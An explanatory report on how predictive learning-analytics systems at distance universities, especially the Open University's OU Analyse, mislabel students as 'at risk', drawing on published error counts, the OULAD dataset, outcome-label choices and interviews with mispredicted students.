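# Bias and mislabelling of students in distance-learning AI systems

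## Distance universities, their students and the systems that predict who will struggle

A distance university teaches people who study at home, at work or elsewhere. Tutors mark assignments and hold online tutorials, and a website called the virtual learning environment (VLE) carries the course materials and forums and logs students' clicks. An open university also admits people without the school qualifications that other universities require. Many of these institutions now use predictive models, which compare a current student's record with those of past students to estimate how likely that student is to miss an assignment, fail or leave. Tutors and advisers use the estimates to decide whom to contact. Some estimates are wrong and lead to mislabelling, in which a student who was coping is labelled "at risk" or a student about to leave gets no label. The models may also be biased, meaning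 that wrong labels affect some groups, such as older or disabled students, more than others.

Most of the published evidence comes from the UK's Open University (OU), which has run a system that predicts which students will struggle since 2014 and has released a large set of student records to researchers. The University of South Africa, Spain's UNED and India's Indira Gandhi National Open University are also distance universities, but their students live and study in different conditions, so OU figures cannot be used in place of theirs. *Implementing Learning Analytics at Scale in African Open Distance Learning* (2025), a case study of the National Open University of Nigeria, also stresses the need for approaches that suit the local context.

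### Open entry and the students it brings

The Open University (OU) received its Royal Charter in 1969 and is now the UK's largest university. Most of its courses have no entry requirements. Students enrol on modules, which are self-contained courses typically worth 30 or 60 credits, and choose how many to take each year. A full-time load is 120 credits a year. According to the OU's *Financial Statements* (2025), the university taught 136,999 students directly in 2024/25, equivalent to 78,318 full-time students, so the average student took a little under 60% of a full-time load. Another 66,230 people were on programmes that the OU validates and partner institutions teach.

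According to the Open University's *Facts and Figures 2022/23*, 22% of undergraduates that year were under 25, 36% were 25 to 34, 24% were 35 to 44, and 18% were 45 or older. About 70% of directly registered students had a job. Some 37,000, roughly a quarter, had a recorded disability. On entry, 36% of undergraduates had at most one A-level (the usual school-leaving examination in England), while 26% already held a higher education qualification, in some cases a postgraduate one. The university's *Access and Participation Plan 2025/26 to 2028/29*, written for the English regulator to explain how it will reduce inequalities, adds that 12% of students are carers, a quarter live in the most deprived fifth of areas, and 1,745 study in prisons and other secure places.

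The median age of new Open University undergraduates fell to 27 in 2025/26, the lowest on record, and almost four in ten were under 25, according to a university news item on its teenage recruits. In Scotland, where the OU has more than 16,450 students, the Open University in Scotland's *Facts and Figures 2024–25* reports that 71% are in work and 30% disclose a disability. One in five new undergraduates there starts without standard university entrance qualifications.

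A campus university that recruits mainly 18-year-olds can assume that its students have had similar schooling, study full time and follow a common timetable that fixes most of their week. At the Open University (OU), a 19-year-old on a full-time load may share a tutor with a 45-year-old nurse who takes one module a year and studies after night shifts. A week with little activity on the virtual learning environment (VLE) may mean different things for these two students.

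### Why prediction appeals to these universities

Tutors at a distance university rarely see their students. Herodotou, who led the Open University's evaluation of its prediction dashboard, describes what online students do between assignments as a "black box" to their teachers (*Predictive learning analytics*, 2021). An online tutor can't see the empty chair or worried face that would alert a lecturer in a seminar room, and may not notice a problem until an assignment fails to arrive. But because most contact takes place online or by phone, it leaves records, and the Open University counts its "wealth of data" on engagement and support needs among its strengths.

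Many students also leave. Between 2018/19 and 2022/23, OU undergraduates completed an average of 71.5% of their modules and passed 68.6%. Degree completion is much lower. Among White students who began between 2012/13 and 2015/16, 35.0% completed a first degree at the OU, against about 71.7% at other part-time providers; among Black students the figures were 31.2% and 64.9%. The comparison is rough, since other providers can select their entrants and some OU students probably never wanted more than a module or two. The university still has a strong reason to act, because the Office for Students, the regulator for England, sets minimum thresholds for student outcomes, and the university acknowledged in 2025 that it still fell short of some of them.

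Open entry adds to the demand for predictions of which students will need help. A selective university uses exam grades to turn away many applicants whom it expects to struggle. The OU does not select by grades for most courses, so it has to work out who needs help after they enrol. It has to do this for well over 100,000 students with about 4,500 part-time tutors, called associate lecturers.

### A week in the life of OU Analyse

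The OU built OU Analyse for this purpose. Every week, the system estimates which students may not submit their next assignment. *Disproved predictions of at-risk students* (Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked at the end of the 2010s.

The weekly run starts with data that the university holds before a module begins: a student's earlier results, number of concurrent modules, demographic details, and whether they are repeating the module. The system then adds the student's activity on the VLE so far. The Open University's *OU Analyse Dashboard* page explains that the VLE supplies these data daily and records individual actions and the type of activity, so a click on a forum can count differently from a click on a quiz.

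Each module has its own model, which the team trains on the previous run of the same module. Those students' outcomes are already known, so each record is labelled "submitted" or "did not submit", and the training procedure searches for combinations of fixed data and clicks that went with each label. Hlosta and colleagues describe a technique called gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The team picks the settings that score best on a separate batch of records. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen non-submitter a higher risk than a randomly chosen submitter, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the 2017–2019 data the models reached 0.89.

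The system then applies the model to the module's current students and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The tutors' dashboard, Early Alert Indicators, shows this score as a colour, with green for students who are likely to submit, amber for those with an average chance and red for those at risk of failing or not submitting. It also shows a percentage for each student's chance of completing and passing the whole module. A separate model produces this percentage, according to *Usage of Early Alerts Indicators on two level 1 modules* from eSTEeM, the OU's centre for research on its own science and technology teaching. The system repeats the calculation the following week with another seven days of clicks and any new assignment results.

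Between updates, the tutor decides what to do. Herodotou describes an engineering student, "Emma", who had scored 100% and 86% on two assignments, then became pregnant and told nobody at the university for fear of losing her place. The system had no record of the pregnancy, but its predictions showed that her work was slipping, and her tutor saw this and rang her. The dashboard's own evaluator chose this example, so it illustrates the intended use but is weak evidence of how tutors usually use the system.

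Descriptions of the OU Analyse system differ by date. *OU Analyse* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version in which four models worked side by side, and course chairs and support staff received weekly lists of students. The university's current web page still describes a system that combines the conclusions of several models, and adds that a justification accompanies each name on the list. Findings about the system therefore apply to the version in use at the time.

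### How many students it covers

The OU tried the system in spring 2014 on two introductory modules with about 1,500 and 3,000 students. That year it also began a £2 million programme to develop and test learning analytics (the analysis of student data to improve teaching), according to an Open University account. By 2020 tutors on all undergraduate modules had access to the dashboard. Whitelock (2024) reported in a Barcelona presentation that it reached more than 500 modules and 86% of students.

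The number of students this represents is less clear. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded a study of fairness in OU Analyse, and DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) credits the system with supporting over 200,000 students. That is far more than the OU teaches directly, but close to its total roll of 204,220, which includes the students of partner institutions. If Whitelock's 86% refers to directly taught students, the number in 2024/25 was nearer 118,000.

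In September 2025 the OU planned to launch a Student Progress Tool, which "builds on and replaces" the Early Alert Indicators dashboard and gives tutors information in real time. The OU Analyse team, based in the university's KMi institute, has also developed a version of the dashboard for students, with predictions and personal study recommendations, according to the Open University's *KMi wins OU recognition of Excellence in Teaching Award*.

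Universities also use other kinds of system. Module recommenders suggest which course a student should take next, usually based on the choices and results of earlier students. Chatbots answer students' questions about their studies in ordinary language and may also give advice. Universities that do not build their own early-warning systems can buy commercial products that do much the same job as OU Analyse. For example, the education company OES markets a Student Engagement Tool that identifies students who need targeted support.

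### The public dataset behind much of the research

Few outsiders can examine a university's live system, but the public can examine the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), a set of anonymised records that members of the OU Analyse team released. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, count 32,593 registrations in it, from 22 runs of seven modules in 2013 and 2014. A registration is one student on one run of a module, so a person who took two modules, or took the same one twice, appears more than once.

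The dataset contains the following fields:

- for each student, gender, region, highest earlier qualification, age band (under 35, 35 to 55, or over 55), deprivation band of the home area, disability (yes or no), number of previous attempts at the module, credits under study, and final result (distinction, pass, fail or withdrawn);
- dates of registration and, where it applies, withdrawal;
- the type, due date and weight of each assignment, with each student's submission date and score;
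- the type of each item on the VLE, and the number of times each student clicked on it each day.

OULAD does not record ethnicity, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether a model makes more mistakes about Black students than about White ones, although the OU's pass rates for the two groups differ by 11.4 percentage points. The dataset also has no fields for employment, caring duties, first language, money troubles, study away from the website or contact with a tutor. Its three age bands and single yes-or-no entry for disability hide large differences within each group. It also does not record when students received their marks, so Lê and colleagues had to assume that a score became available as soon as the student submitted the work.

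The records are also more than a decade old. The Open University's *Facts and Figures 2013/14* lists 20,831 students with disabilities. By 2022/23 there were 37,118, while the number of students in work had fallen only slightly, from 106,291 to 104,341. Part of the rise may be because students have become more willing to disclose a disability. The share of undergraduates with a declared mental health difficulty nearly doubled between 2015/16 and 2022/23, from 6.9% to 13.4%.

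The seven modules are also not typical of the OU today. In OULAD, 52.8% of registrations ended in failure or withdrawal. This share is the base rate, the proportion of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. Across the OU's undergraduate modules in recent years, the base rate was about 31%, though the two counts may treat very early withdrawals differently. Researchers still use the dataset. It won an Educational Data Mining Society prize in 2023 (Open University, *Media*), and *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) tested fairness methods on it.

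### The four results of a flag

A flag is an "at risk" label that a tutor, adviser or student sees. The system flags students whose predicted risk is above a set threshold. After the deadline, each prediction falls into one of four categories. A correct flag is one given to a student who did not submit, and a false alarm is one given to a student who did. A missed student was not flagged and did not submit, while a correct non-flag means that the student was not flagged and submitted.

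Hlosta and colleagues published counts for OU Analyse. They took predictions made two weeks before the first assignment on 17 first-level science and technology modules between 2017 and 2019, and kept only the predictions with at least 85% confidence, whichever outcome the model predicted.

| Prediction | Student did not submit | Student submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: will not submit | 2,671 correct flags | 383 false alarms |
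| Not flagged: will submit | 1,507 missed students | 33,512 correct non-flags |

The model was right in 95% of these 38,073 cases, but a system that never flagged anybody would have been right in 89% of them, because that is the share of students who submitted. The model missed far more students than it flagged wrongly. One flag in eight was a false alarm, while more than a third of the students who did not submit had no flag.

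These are the model's easier cases, since the selection left out 12,369 less certain predictions. With the threshold at 0.5 and all 50,442 predictions included, nearly a third of the flags were false alarms, and the model flagged only 59% of the students who went on to miss the assignment.

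## What an "at risk" label says, and the ways it can be wrong

A red entry on the OU's dashboard is based on one estimate, the chance that a student will miss the next assignment. A tutor who phones the student because of it also assumes that the student needs help and that a call would help. If the tutor then speaks of "my at-risk students", the tutor is using the estimate to describe the students themselves. The label therefore combines a forecast, a judgement of need, a claim that help would work and a description of a person. Counts of false alarms and missed students test only the forecast.

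### Forecast, need, benefit and description

An "at risk" label can be right in one sense and wrong in another, as four invented students show. The first, Asha, has good marks and a busy month at work. Her module is one of a limited number that automatically replace a low or zero score with a higher one based on the student's other assignments, according to the Open University's *Assessment Banking Rules 2026/27*. She decides to skip the fourth assignment. The forecast that she will not submit is right, but she is not a weak student, she does not need help, and a call would not change her plan.

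Ben will hand in his work on time and pass, so a forecast of trouble would be wrong. But he is nursing his father and sleeping four hours a night. He is clearly not disengaged, and he needs help, though not the kind his tutor can give. Carla is heading for a comfortable pass and doesn't need help, but twenty minutes on essay structure would raise her next mark by ten points. Dev finds the module dull and does as little as he can, so "disengaged" describes him accurately. He will still submit and pass, though, and he is happy with that, so a call would only annoy him.

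*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for needing help. It describes two composite students, based on fieldwork at a public college in Ontario. The system flags a nineteen-year-old who is managing well, largely because of her postcode and funding and because she is the first in her family to attend college. It does not flag an international student who is struggling in his third language, because past international students usually completed their programmes. His adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the next term.

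The benefit of help is harder to check than a forecast, because nobody can observe the same student's outcome both with and without help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in causal inference notation. Let Y(0) be a student's outcome without help, Y(1) the outcome with it, and X what the record contains. A forecast of a student's risk if no help is given estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for students with that record. The benefit of help is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change. Suppose a reminder doubles every student's odds of submitting. A 5% chance of submitting becomes 9.5%, a 50% chance becomes 67%, and a 95% chance becomes 97%. The student who started at 50% gains most, although the student at 5% was at greatest risk.

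Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar pattern among more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. Two randomised trials tested text and email reminders to renew applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only some students. Choosing those least likely to file would have done very poorly. The best policy started with students whose likelihood of filing was in the middle range and left the least likely until last. In one of the years, reminding half the students in this order would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone. A university therefore cannot assume from a risk score that support will do most for the students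 who are furthest behind, though this may well be true of more intensive help, such as a long talk with a tutor.

An accurate forecast can direct help to the wrong people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hospital that uses predicted survival to decide who receives a cancer therapy. The therapy goes to patients who would not benefit from it instead of those who would. The model still looks accurate afterwards, because the patients harmed by its use were the ones predicted to do badly.

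Liu and colleagues accept that institutions can have good reasons to put the people at highest risk first, such as the belief that the neediest have the strongest claim, but ask them to state and debate that choice. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) objects to the label itself, arguing that dropout prediction perpetuates the stigma of "the dropout" however accurate the system is.

### Choosing the outcome to predict

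Someone also has to choose the outcome label, the recorded result that a model learns to predict. The choice often depends on what data an organisation already stores. Liu and colleagues give the example of American healthcare systems that predict patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical need, because billing records contain costs. The equivalent records at a distance university are submission dates, marks and changes of registration.

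The label "will not submit the next assignment" lets the tutor act before the deadline, and the university learns within weeks whether the forecast was right. However, it counts any submission as a success, even a page of desperate notes. It can also be wrong when a student returns from a break. Under the OU's current rules, a student who has "banked" the scores of three assignments starts again at the fourth, and so submits nothing new for the first three. OULAD marks banked scores, but *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) explains that an unsubmitted assignment has no recorded result, so analysts have to infer from the gap that the student did not submit it.

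A "will fail" label is more closely related to what the student has learned, but the result is known only at the end of a module, typically after nine months, and only for students who stay. *A temporal attention-based hybrid deep learning model for student performance* leaves out everyone in OULAD who withdrew, so a model trained this way has no examples of students who left.

A "will withdraw" label covers students who leave with good marks, but only if they withdraw formally. Under the Open University's *Changing Your Study Plans Policy 2026/27*, a student has to tell the support team by phone, letter or email. Someone who stops working without telling them may stay registered and end with a fail. The withdrawal takes effect from the day of contact or the last day of active study, whichever is earlier, so the official date may fall before the student decided to leave.

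Researchers also differ on which withdrawals to count. da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, require a valid withdrawal date and find 7,387 in OULAD, while the dataset's own result column contains 10,156. The base rate changes with each choice:

| Outcome label | Registrations with the outcome | Registrations included | Base rate |
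|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or withdrew | 17,208 | 32,593 | 52.8% |
| Withdrew | 10,156 | 32,593 | 31.2% |
| Withdrew, with a valid date | 7,387 | 32,593 | 22.7% |
| Failed, leaving out students who withdrew | 7,052 | 22,437 | 31.4% |

Some outcome labels also reflect the prejudices of the people who recorded them. In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn describe a model of school violence that uses records from a school that punishes pupils of one race for an act but overlooks the same act by pupils of another. Staff have less room for this kind of judgement when they record missed deadlines. But a student who knows the rules, or knows whom to ask, is probably more likely to withdraw formally than to fail by default.

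### When failure and withdrawal become one label

Lê and colleagues, as is common with OULAD, combine failure and withdrawal into one "at-risk" label. A model trained on this label estimates the sum of the two probabilities. One student might have a 55% chance of withdrawing and a 5% chance of failing, and another the reverse, but both would appear as 60%. The first may need advice about money or a study break, while the second may need somebody to explain the mathematics. Withdrawals make up 59% of the merged group, so they influence the model more than failures do.

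The merged label also counts some sensible decisions as failures. Robson (2020), in *Part-Time Distance Learners' Experiences Of Study Breaks*, interviewed three OU students who had paused a module and come back. "Patrick" deferred near the end of a languages degree, when his third child arrived and he was starting a business, then returned the next year and passed. Current OU rules require a student who defers to withdraw and then register for a later run. OULAD has no separate result for deferral and records everyone who unregisters as "Withdrawn". A break like Patrick's would therefore count as unsuccessful, and his return would be a separate registration.

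Even so, a deferral is often a sign of trouble. According to Robson, more than 5,000 OU students a year bank their assignments and take a break. Fewer than two thirds return the following year, and fewer than half of those complete the module, so fewer than a third of those who pause complete it on their return. Persuading more of them to return may not help, since Robson cites an internal OU evaluation in which a high proportion of the students who registered again after a call from an adviser did not pass.

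An accountant might join a statistics module to learn one technique for work, learn it by February and leave before the exam. Her departure lowers the university's completion rate, even though she got what she came for. OU students can take single modules without working towards a degree, but OULAD does not record why students leave, so it cannot be used to count cases like hers. Woodley (2004) subtitled his research review, *Conceptualizing Student Dropout in Part-Time Distance Education*, "Pathologizing the Normal?". In the same journal issue, Yorke (2004) observed in *Retention, Persistence and Success in On-Campus Higher Education* that words such as "retention" and "persistence" reflect the interests of different parties.

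A student may also find a module too hard and switch to another in the third week. The OU allows changes up to 28 days after the start if a place is available. If the university processes the switch as an unregistration, OULAD shows a withdrawal. The dataset has no record of how the student did in the new module unless that module is one of the seven it covers.

Part-time study makes all these cases more common. A degree that takes three years full time takes about five at the OU's average study load, so births, bereavements and new jobs are more likely during the degree. Students register for individual modules, so they can stop or change direction between modules or during one. Open entry also brings in people who are trying out a subject or working out what level of study suits them.

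The university has its own reasons to count these departures. Under its rules on academic progress, withdrawing from most undergraduate modules counts as not successfully completing them, and a student who comes back after deferring has to pay a further module fee. An administrator planning for completion rates may reasonably want to predict the merged outcome, but that prediction is much less useful to a tutor deciding what to say to a student on the phone.

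### How earlier help alters the record

If a tutor phones a student who is about to give up and the student then passes, the university records the same result as for a student who was never in difficulty. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flu vaccination. After a successful campaign, flu looks less dangerous, and someone reading the new figures naively could conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

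Suppose 100 students share a pattern of clicks and marks that used to lead to 60 missed assignments. The model gives them a 60% risk, tutors call them all, and the calls prevent 30 of the missed assignments. The next model is trained on this run, in which only 30 of the 100 missed the assignment, so it gives the same pattern a 30% risk. With a threshold of 50%, none of the 100 students with that pattern the following year is flagged or called, and 60 miss the assignment again. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can make the score alternate between two values or converge on one that already includes its own effect, though their theorems concern an idealised system. OU Analyse trains each module's model on the previous run, but the effect there is probably weaker than in this example, since few calls can be so successful.

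The calls also distort measures of accuracy. When a flag leads to a call and the student then submits, the flag counts as a false alarm. Some of the 383 false alarms that Hlosta and colleagues counted may have been for students whom a tutor helped in time.

If tutors reach some groups more easily than others, the distortion will differ between groups. Suppose students who work night shifts rarely answer the phone. Calls help fewer of them, their records look worse, and the next model gives them higher risk scores than day workers who began with the same difficulties. Analysts could correct for this if they knew who had received help, but da Silva and colleagues note that institutions hold rich learning data and no record of interventions. With that record, a university could train what Liu and colleagues call a counterfactual risk model, which predicts a student's outcome both with and without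 help. Liley and colleagues also discuss a "hold-out" group of students whose scores nobody acts on. This would give cleaner data, but some students in the group would miss a call that might have kept them on the module.

### Naming groups of students

Some systems sort students into groups instead of predicting an outcome. A clustering program groups students who are similar on measures such as weekly clicks, active days and marks. Several researchers have done this with OULAD, according to *Distributional regression modeling via generalized additive models for location, scale, and shape*. The program numbers the groups, and a person then names them.

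Suppose the students in group 3 average 12 clicks a week on the VLE and a mark of 58. "Few clicks, marks near 58" is a fair summary. Calling them "disengaged" adds a claim about their motivation, but some may have printed the materials and studied offline. "Low achiever" adds a claim about ability, though 58 is well above the 40 needed to pass an OU assignment. Some common grouping methods also return as many groups as the analyst asks for, so one group will always have the lowest average, even on a module that everybody passes.

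The same thing can happen without clustering. In their simulation, da Silva and colleagues flag a student after seven days with "no LMS engagement", where LMS (learning management system) is another name for a VLE. The rule detects only a week without recorded activity on the website. They carefully describe total clicks as a proxy for engagement, but they also write about timing support to "the onset of disengagement", which treats a gap in the log as a change in the student's attitude.

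### A rough label as a reason to call

A tutor can act on a label that is imperfect. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) describes its model as an imperfect first check that can indicate which students need a closer look. A worsening prediction was enough to make the tutor of "Emma", the pregnant engineering student, ring her. Research outside distance universities gives this argument some support. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites work in which alerts from instructors were associated with fewer withdrawals and higher grades. It also cites a study of community colleges in which coaching guided by predictions helped students to stay enrolled, though by different amounts for different groups.

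The argument is strongest when the call is short and begins with an open question. The call then takes two minutes of Asha's time, and a student in Patrick's position hears about deferral before the next deadline. The flag should expire after that deadline. Students without a flag also need an easy way to ask for help, because students like Ben will never be flagged.

The argument that a mistaken flag does little harm is weaker when staff have too little time. The adviser whom McConvey and colleagues imagine has a month to work through forty flagged students, so each meeting with a student who is coping takes time from one who is not. The college needs to know whom a meeting would help, and it cannot learn that from a risk score alone. The argument fails altogether if someone uses the label for another purpose. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model built to detect disengagement so that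 teachers can respond, which somebody then uses to grade participation. A student wrongly labelled as disengaged could then lose marks, when the original use would have led only to a short phone call.

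## Why the same study record can mean different things for different learners

A nurse who downloads a month of course materials before a run of night shifts may not click on the VLE for ten days. A student who has given up will not click either. If the rest of their records match, a model gives both the same risk, and a tutor who treats the two alike will be wrong about one of them. Such mistakes would be easier to accept if they fell on students at random. The argument that they fall more heavily on some kinds of student has three premises and a conclusion:

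1. A model learns the average link between recorded behaviour and outcome.
2. That link differs between learner profiles, the circumstances that students bring to their studies, such as age, work, health and study habits.
3. The records do not show which profile a student has, or they contain too few students with that profile.
4. Some profiles therefore get more wrong labels than others, or wrong labels of a different kind.

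### Few clicks from two kinds of student

In a hypothetical course, 150 students have hardly clicked on the VLE two weeks before an assignment. Ninety of them normally study online, and 80% of those will not submit. The other 60 work from downloaded files, and only 20% of those will not submit. The VLE does not log how long anyone spends reading a downloaded file, so the model cannot tell the two groups apart. If similar students had the same results last year, the model gives everyone the pooled risk of 84 in 150, or 56%, and flags all of them if the threshold is 50%.

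| | Study online | Study from downloads | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with few clicks | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Will not submit | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Will submit | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Wrong labels if the model flags everyone | 18 (20%) | 48 (80%) | 66 (44%) |
| Wrong labels if the model flags nobody | 72 (80%) | 12 (20%) | 84 (56%) |

The 56% is correct for the 150 students as a whole, but neither group's risk is close to it. Changing the threshold does not help. At 60% the model flags nobody, which avoids the 48 false alarms among students who use downloads but misses 72 students who study online. If the university knew how each student worked, it could flag only the 90 who study online and make 30 mistakes (18 false alarms and 12 missed students) instead of 66.

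Knowing which group a student belongs to changes the label only when the group's true risk and the pooled risk are on opposite sides of the threshold. If 60% of the students who use downloads failed to submit, for example, both groups would be above the 50% threshold, and the university would flag everyone even if it could tell the groups apart.

### What a model averages

A model learns averages almost by definition. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) considers people whose recorded details are identical. A model has to give them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome, E[Y | X = x], where Y is the outcome and x is the record they share. A student whose result is far from the average for their record gets a poor prediction even if the model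 has estimated that average perfectly.

A model's averaging hides only the differences between learners that are missing from the records. For example, the decision trees in OU Analyse can treat few clicks differently for a student who is repeating a module than for a newcomer, because the university records repeats.

A flexible model can also learn that more activity is not always better. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) grouped students on a computing course, apparently not a distance one, by how much they used Moodle, a common VLE. Most of those who used it least failed. A few of the heaviest users also failed, perhaps because they kept checking their grades instead of studying. A model could learn both patterns, but moderate users' exam scores varied widely, and the amount of use could not predict which of them would fail.

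### Equal hours online, unequal chances

The OU has good evidence that students with similar activity have different chances of success. Nguyen, Rienties and Richardson (2019), in *Learning analytics to uncover inequality in behavioural engagement and academic attainment*, analysed 149,672 students on 401 OU modules in 2017/18. They estimated hours on the VLE from the time between clicks, and capped implausibly long gaps. Students who failed spent an average of 21 hours on the site per module, those with an ordinary pass 51 hours, and those with excellent marks 73 hours.

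The researchers then compared students with the same hours online, gender, ethnicity, type of employment and earlier qualifications, on modules of the same level and size. Compared with students aged 35 to 46, those under 25 had 1.52 times the odds of completing a module, and those aged 56 and over had 0.63 times the odds. So if a 40-year-old had a 70% chance of completing, a 22-year-old with the same hours and background would have about a 78% chance, and a 60-year-old about 60%. Students who could not work because of long-term sickness or disability had 0.56 times the odds of those in full-time work.

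Ethnicity made little difference to whether students completed, but a large difference to whether they passed. Among students who completed, Black students' odds of passing were 0.40 times those of White students. If White students had a 90% chance of passing, Black students would have about a 78% chance.

Hours also differed between students who got the same result. The coefficients imply that, compared with students aged 35 to 46, those under 25 had spent about a quarter less time on the VLE and those aged 56 and over had spent nearly 40% more. Black students had spent about 12% more time than White students. A university that flagged everyone below a fixed number of hours would therefore tend to overstate the risk of young students and understate the risk of older ones.

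These results support the second premise, with some limits. They show that students with equal hours had unequal chances, but not that an extra hour helps one group more than another, because the statistical model gave time online the same weight for everyone. Hours spent with a book or a downloaded file are not counted, so part of the difference may be unrecorded work. The count also stops when a student's registration ends, so low hours among students who left are partly a result of leaving. The figures cover whole modules, whereas a tutor has to act on the first few weeks.

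### Poor measures and pooled groups

Measurement bias is one fault that can make the same record mislead about different students. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the term for bias that arises when designers choose and measure the quantities a model uses, which are often proxies for something else. The harm is greatest when the proxy works better for some groups than for others. Clicks are a fair measure of study for someone who reads on the website, but a very poor one for someone who reads a printed book.

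Aggregation bias arises when one model is used for groups in which the same inputs are associated with different outcomes. Logging every minute of study would not remove it, since a student who is repeating a module may need fewer hours than a newcomer to reach the same mark. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender. A single model of diabetes complications may therefore be suboptimal for every group, even if all groups are equally represented in the data.

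Baker and Hawn describe a similar result from schools. Software for detecting pupils' emotions worked less well for urban, rural and suburban pupils when it was trained on all three groups together than when it was trained on each group separately. The same may not happen with missed assignments at a distance university, but the result shows that pooling data from different groups can harm the majority as well as a minority.

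Correcting measurement bias requires a better measure of study, while correcting aggregation bias requires a model that can tell the groups apart. Collecting more of the same data helps with neither. In the example, adding data from another ten thousand students whose offline reading nobody logs would leave the pooled risk at 56%.

In that example the faults overlap, because a poor measure of study makes a low click count mean different things in the two groups. Suresh and Guttag accept that one system can have several of the biases they describe at once.

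### How much of a profile the records show

The third premise is too strong without qualification. OU Analyse already uses demographic details and earlier results, and study habits can also show up in the log. A student who downloads every unit in the first week and then stops using the site has a different log from one who never started, and a flexible model might learn the difference. If a student has already passed two modules with few clicks, that history might help correct a false alarm. The premise is more convincing for new students, for those who work from printed books, and for circumstances the university may never hear about, such as caring for a parent.

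*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example of how missing information can mislead a model. Most past students on a mathematics course already knew the subject well, and those who skipped the videos did so because they did not need them. The model learned that little time on videos predicts success. When a new student skips the videos because he is lost, the model confidently predicts that he will pass, so his teachers do not step in and he fails.

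The researchers looked for real errors of this kind on six courses at a European university. Three were campus courses on which students prepared online before class, and three were MOOCs, free online courses open to anybody. They counted a prediction as confident if the predicted risk of failure was at least 75% or at most 25%. Confident errors were more common on the campus courses, where the logs covered only the preparation, than on the MOOCs, where they covered most of the students' work. Distance modules that rely on printed books or downloads may have the same weakness as the campus courses.

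Galici and colleagues then tested what students with wrong predictions had in common. Gender and place of origin did not help explain the errors, but behaviour such as how often students played and paused videos did. They suggest that the missing information is often in neither the logs nor the university's database, for instance when a student learns steadily offline. If so, a comparison of men and women might find no unfairness even though students who work offline get most of the false alarms. The test was rough, because the researchers had no data on age, disability or employment, and their regression scored correct, uncertain and confidently wrong predictions as 0, 1 and 2, as if these were steps on a scale.

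### Confident predictions that turned out wrong

Hlosta and colleagues studied errors of this kind at the OU. To focus on clear mistakes, they kept only OU Analyse's confident predictions about the first assignment. They set the confidence threshold at 85% because predictions above it were calibrated, while precision dropped between 80% and 85%.

The 383 false alarms were 12.5% of the confident flags. The 1,507 missed students were 36% of those who did not submit, but only 4.3% of those the system confidently predicted would submit.

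A false-alarm share of 12.5% does not by itself indicate a fault. If a group of students has an 85% to 100% risk of not submitting, up to 15% of them can be expected to submit. The figure would support the four-step argument only if the errors were concentrated in particular profiles, so the reasons for the errors matter more than their total.

The researchers first looked for reasons in the data, including activity after the prediction date. False alarms often involved a late burst of work. Of 212 confidently flagged students who were active on the VLE in the last week before the deadline, 164 submitted. The students the model missed were harder to explain, and the only clear pattern was a sudden stop on modules where students normally click a lot. Of the 292 students who fitted that pattern, 242 did not submit. The model could not have used either pattern, since both appeared after it made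 its predictions.

The team then emailed 527 students whose results had contradicted a confident prediction, and interviewed 27 of them by phone or Skype, a response rate of about 5%. Fourteen had submitted after the system flagged them as unlikely to, and 13 had not submitted although it predicted they would.

Among the 14 false alarms, five students had done most of their work offline or with other materials. One needed to study while travelling. Another, whose first language was not English, preferred audio from outside the course. Two used WhatsApp to talk to fellow students because the module forum was slow. Four students already knew the material for the first assignment, from experience or because they had taken the module before. Six had fallen behind because of illness, family problems, a late loan, a faulty computer or low motivation, and then caught up. One of these students was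 too ill to study and guessed the answers correctly.

Eight of the 14 reported prior knowledge, study away from the website, or both, so their low click counts did not mean they had made little progress. Some of the flags were still useful. The two students repeating the module submitted the first assignment but failed the module again. OU Analyse had a record of their earlier attempts, so a missing field cannot explain its errors about them.

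The 13 students the system missed gave different reasons for not submitting. Four had problems with student finance. The university removed one of them from the module on 12 December, and five days later the loan body wrote that it would pay the fees. The student assumed that re-registering was impossible and stopped studying. Another, a high achiever, moved to a later start date because of money but remained active on the VLE while the university processed the change, so the system kept predicting that the student would submit.

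Four of the missed students were taking a full-time load of 120 credits and postponed one of their modules. Others had family responsibilities, and one of them emailed a tutor and got no reply. One student skipped the assignment because it counted for only 7% of the coursework mark. Two eventually passed the module. One of these two was ill, had struggled with English as a second language and did not think the work good enough to submit.

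Most of these missed students studied in a typical way, but their plans or circumstances changed. Hidden learner profiles therefore seem to explain many of the false alarms but few of the missed students. In the OU's confident predictions, missed students outnumbered false alarms by about four to one.

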